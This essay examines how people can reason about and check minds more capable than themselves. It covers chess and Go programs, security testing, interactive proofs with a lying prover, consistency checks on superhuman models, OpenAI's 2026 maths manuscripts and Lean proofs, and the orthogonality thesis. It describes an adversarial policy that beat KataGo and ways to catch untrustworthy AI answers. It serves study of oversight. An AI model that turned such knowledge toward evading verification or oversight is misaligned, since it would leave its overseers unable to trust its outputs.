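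The club player can infer that she will lose only if she knows that her opponent is skilled and what it is trying to do. Being unable to predict its moves is not enough, because an opponent who moved at random would be at least as hard to predict, and she would expect to beat it. The opponent's goal matters because skill can serve other ends than winning. A father playing chess with his small daughter may be trying to lose, and then his skill makes her more likely to win. Deep Blue's programmers knew which positions it would try to reach because they had written its goal.

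We can sometimes recognise ability without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that seems very well designed. We might notice that it wastes less heat than any engine we can build, and infer that its makers were better engineers than we are, even if we didn't know what the machine was for.

The inference also depends on the domain of the contest. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. If a mind surpasses us only at chess, we can still defeat it by switching it off, but we can't tell which of our advantages would remain against a mind whose range of abilities we don't know.

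Even within one game, a program may be much better than people and still lose to some strategies, so its record against professionals may not predict how it will do against an unfamiliar one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into a particular kind of blunder, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. A strong human amateur then learned the strategy and beat KataGo too.

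### What it could do at least

If a human can find a way to do something, a mind that dominates humans at such tasks can find one too. Studying what people can do therefore gives us a lower bound on what such a mind can do.

Suppose a bank hires someone to test its security, and she breaks into its computers within a week. The bank should then assume a mind that dominates her at this work could also break in. If she fails, the bank learns much less, because a better mind might find a way in that she missed.

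The lower bound is on what the mind can do, not on what it will choose to do. Most locksmiths could burgle their neighbours but never do. The tester's success shows that the bank can't safely rely on the mind being unable to get in, but it doesn't show that the mind will try.

The mind also needs the same opportunities. If the tester got in by walking through an unlocked door, a program without a body couldn't do the same. If she used a password a friend told her, a more intelligent mind that had never met the friend might not be able to guess it.

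A higher success rate doesn't establish the lower bound either. Suppose a person solves 60 of 100 problems and a machine solves 90. The person may have solved all 10 that the machine missed, so we can be certain only that the machine solved at least 50 of her 60. To conclude that it can solve whatever she can, we need to know that it does at least as well on each problem.

The bound is even weaker if the mind surpasses us only in some domains, because many plans need several kinds of ability. The tester might have telephoned an employee, pretended to be a colleague, and used what he told her to find a flaw in the software. A machine that was better than her with software but very bad at telephone conversations might never find that way in. It might still find another way, but her success wouldn't prove that it could. A mind that outperforms every individual may also be unable to match a large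 team.

### What no mind could do

Some limits come from the problem itself, so they apply to every mind. However intelligent a mind is, it can't find two whole numbers whose ratio is √2, because there is a proof that none exist. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem applies only to minds that a computer program could imitate. A mind that somehow worked like one of his oracles could escape that limit.

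Physics limits what a mind can predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives an example. Each time the ball bounces off a round obstacle, any error in our estimate of its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to about 2.4 centimetres. The error is then as large as the obstacles, so we can't tell where the ball will go next.

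AI Impacts assumes that nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. The exact figure hardly matters, because a measurement a thousand times finer would let us predict only about four more bounces. This limits prediction, but control is often easier. A pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be 12 bounces from now, since she can watch it and use the flippers when it comes near.

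As with noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play the following game perfectly. Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last stick wins. If a superintelligence goes first, a child can beat it every time. After each of its turns, she takes enough sticks to bring the round's total to four, so she takes the last stick in the fifth round.

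*What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" for a mind if it is too complicated for that mind to make perfect decisions. We should expect a better mind to surprise us only in domains that are rich for us, and the stick game isn't rich for us. But real situations rarely have such fixed rules. A superintelligence that wanted to win might persuade the child to go first.

These limits apply equally to a mind that surpasses us only in some domains, although it may fall well short of them in others. The greater danger is treating an unsolved problem as a proven limit, as Bohr did with life. Much of the internet's security has relied on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, but nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't factor them quickly.

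### Checking an answer we could not find

Factoring also shows how we can learn from a mind without trusting it. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it wasn't, but his method didn't reveal its factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole presented them:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

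Cole reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Checking his answer by hand takes 9 × 12 = 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The check is the same whether the factors come from Cole, a superintelligence or a known liar, and it doesn't depend on what else that mind can do.

Many answers are harder to check. If a machine claims that exactly 700 trillion combinations of switches will turn on a light, trying every combination might take longer than a lifetime. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker can test such answers surprisingly well by asking the machine further questions.

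His theorem is about an interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover about a claim. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a very small probability.

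Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs of this kind. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that the two sets are the same.

He built on a method for checking totals that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. A tiny example shows how it works. Suppose a light comes on if switch x or switch y is on, and write 1 for on and 0 for off. The expression x + y − xy is then 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The light is on for three of the four combinations, but a lying prover claims that the total is 4:

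1. The verifier asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, whose values for x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support its lie, the prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11, so the prover must now defend 11 as the total over y = 0 and y = 1 when x is 5. The true total is 6.
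3. The verifier asks for a formula in y. The true one is 5 − 4y. The prover needs values that add up to 11, so it sends y + 5.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7 for y. The false formula gives 12. The verifier can now calculate the original expression for itself, and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so it knows that the prover lied.

A false formula and the true one describe different straight lines, which cross at most once. The prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks a crossing point. If the verifier chooses from a million numbers each time, that will happen at most about twice in a million attempts. The method is unnecessary for two switches, but 100 switches have more than 10^30 combinations, and the verifier needs only about 100 rounds. Longer expressions produce curves that can cross more often, so the verifier has to choose from a larger range of numbers.

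Shamir extended the method to every question in PSPACE. For many board games, these include whether the first player can force a win on a board of any given size, provided the number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the board. A verifier that played badly could therefore become almost certain who would win, without learning how to play well or understanding why that player wins.

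The theorem applies only if we can state the question in exact mathematical form, which we can't do for "Is this law fair?" The prover must also be unable to foresee or influence the verifier's random choices. Finally, it must be able to calculate the true formulas, which for some questions could take any real machine longer than the age of the universe. A machine that surpasses us in many domains might still be unable to prove a true claim in this way, so its failure wouldn't show that the claim is false.

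### Catching contradictions

When we can't check an answer, we can compare it with the mind's other answers. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Leela Chess Zero plays chess much better than any human, so they couldn't judge whether it had evaluated a position correctly. But they knew that some changes to a position don't affect who is winning. For example, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, we can rotate the board, because only pawns have to move in a particular direction.

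Leela sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. The researchers found similar contradictions in language models. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. A model asked to make bail decisions sometimes released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

If a system gives two answers that contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without knowing which one or being as capable as the system. But the chess engine Leela contradicts itself and still plays better than any human, so failing a consistency test doesn't show that a system is worse than we are.

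Paleka and other colleagues developed the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), where they measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, since the candidates can't both win.

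The researchers also compared these measurements with what later happened, and found that forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. This is useful because it lets us compare forecasters before the events happen, but it may not hold for a system trained to pass the tests. For example, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening never contradicts itself on that point, but its forecasts are uninformative.

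### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, sorted into 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

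For some of these results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website to the results in computer science and related fields, marks it with a Lean badge.

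Many of the other results had no formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share released with formal proofs at about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, gives about 42% of the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, or because the two sources count results differently. The share also varied by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty and found that only one had a formal proof.

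Problems appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

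Lean proofs are the strongest evidence so far for any of these results. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own major result related to the Unique Games Conjecture, but their separate work doesn't check OpenAI's proof. Further formal proofs may come quickly. Quanta reports that in September Anthropic used AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

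Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person has to judge whether the statement in the code is the one that mathematicians care about. Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets the word "prime". Lean will accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, and the conjecture will be no closer to a solution. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) makes this point about an earlier set of results from OpenAI.

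The Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's separate September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

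We also can't check a proof we haven't seen. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. But the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can examine it, they have much less reason to believe the result than Cole's audience had to believe his.

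We can't infer from the formally checked results how many of the others are right. OpenAI may have been unable to formalise some proofs because they contain gaps, in which case the unchecked ones will have more errors. A model may also surpass us at finding proofs without surpassing us at explaining them. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lean can establish that such a result is true, but mathematicians still have to understand the argument to use its ideas elsewhere.

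### Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can't infer a mind's final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, from how intelligent it is. A mind could prove theorems for us and still want something we would hate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, with a few exceptions such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to have.

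A chess program illustrates the case for this thesis. It predicts where each move will lead and uses its goal to choose among the results. If we reversed the goal, so that the program tried to get itself checkmated, it would need to look ahead just as skilfully. Similarly, a mind that understood exactly how drugs affect the body could use that understanding to cure people or to poison them.

Many philosophers have thought that greater reason brings moral insight. Kant held that the moral law applies to every rational being, and that we can discover it through reason. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry us further than we meant to go. To justify her conduct to her own group, a person must give reasons the others can accept. She may then notice that the same reasons apply to outsiders, and find no good excuse for ignoring those outsiders.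 A more intelligent mind might follow such reasoning further than we have.

Bostrom's reply depends on his definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that even if a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, a mind could have all of that skill without being fully rational in this sense.

The reply works, but it makes the thesis narrower than it first appears. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for danger from superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But intelligence has to mean skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are, to support the claim that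 such machines could have any goal. I think this objection identifies a real gap, because a mind that could examine everything except its own goals would lack an ability that ordinary people have.

But a mind can examine a goal and keep it. If a mind dominated us at moral reasoning, it could work out what people owe one another at least as well as any philosopher. This is a lower bound on its ability, and like the locksmith's skill, it doesn't determine what the mind will choose. A fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. To conclude that the mind would behave well, we must also assume that anyone who sees what is right will want to do it strongly enough to outweigh their other goals. Philosophers have argued about versions of that premise since Socrates, and much human behaviour counts against it.

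Bostrom's thesis therefore seems right about what is possible, given his definition of intelligence, but it doesn't establish what is likely. Developers don't choose a machine's goals at random, and how they train it may make some goals much more probable than others. We would have to study the training and the machine's behaviour to find out which, since we can't infer this from its intelligence or from the thesis.

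If a mind surpassed us in science and engineering but not in moral reasoning, even someone who agreed with Kant or Singer would have no reason to expect it to be morally wiser than we are. Without knowing its goals, we would also have much more trouble predicting what it would bring about. A club player who didn't know whether the champion was trying to win, lose or keep the game going as long as possible couldn't say how the game would end, however sure she was of his skill.
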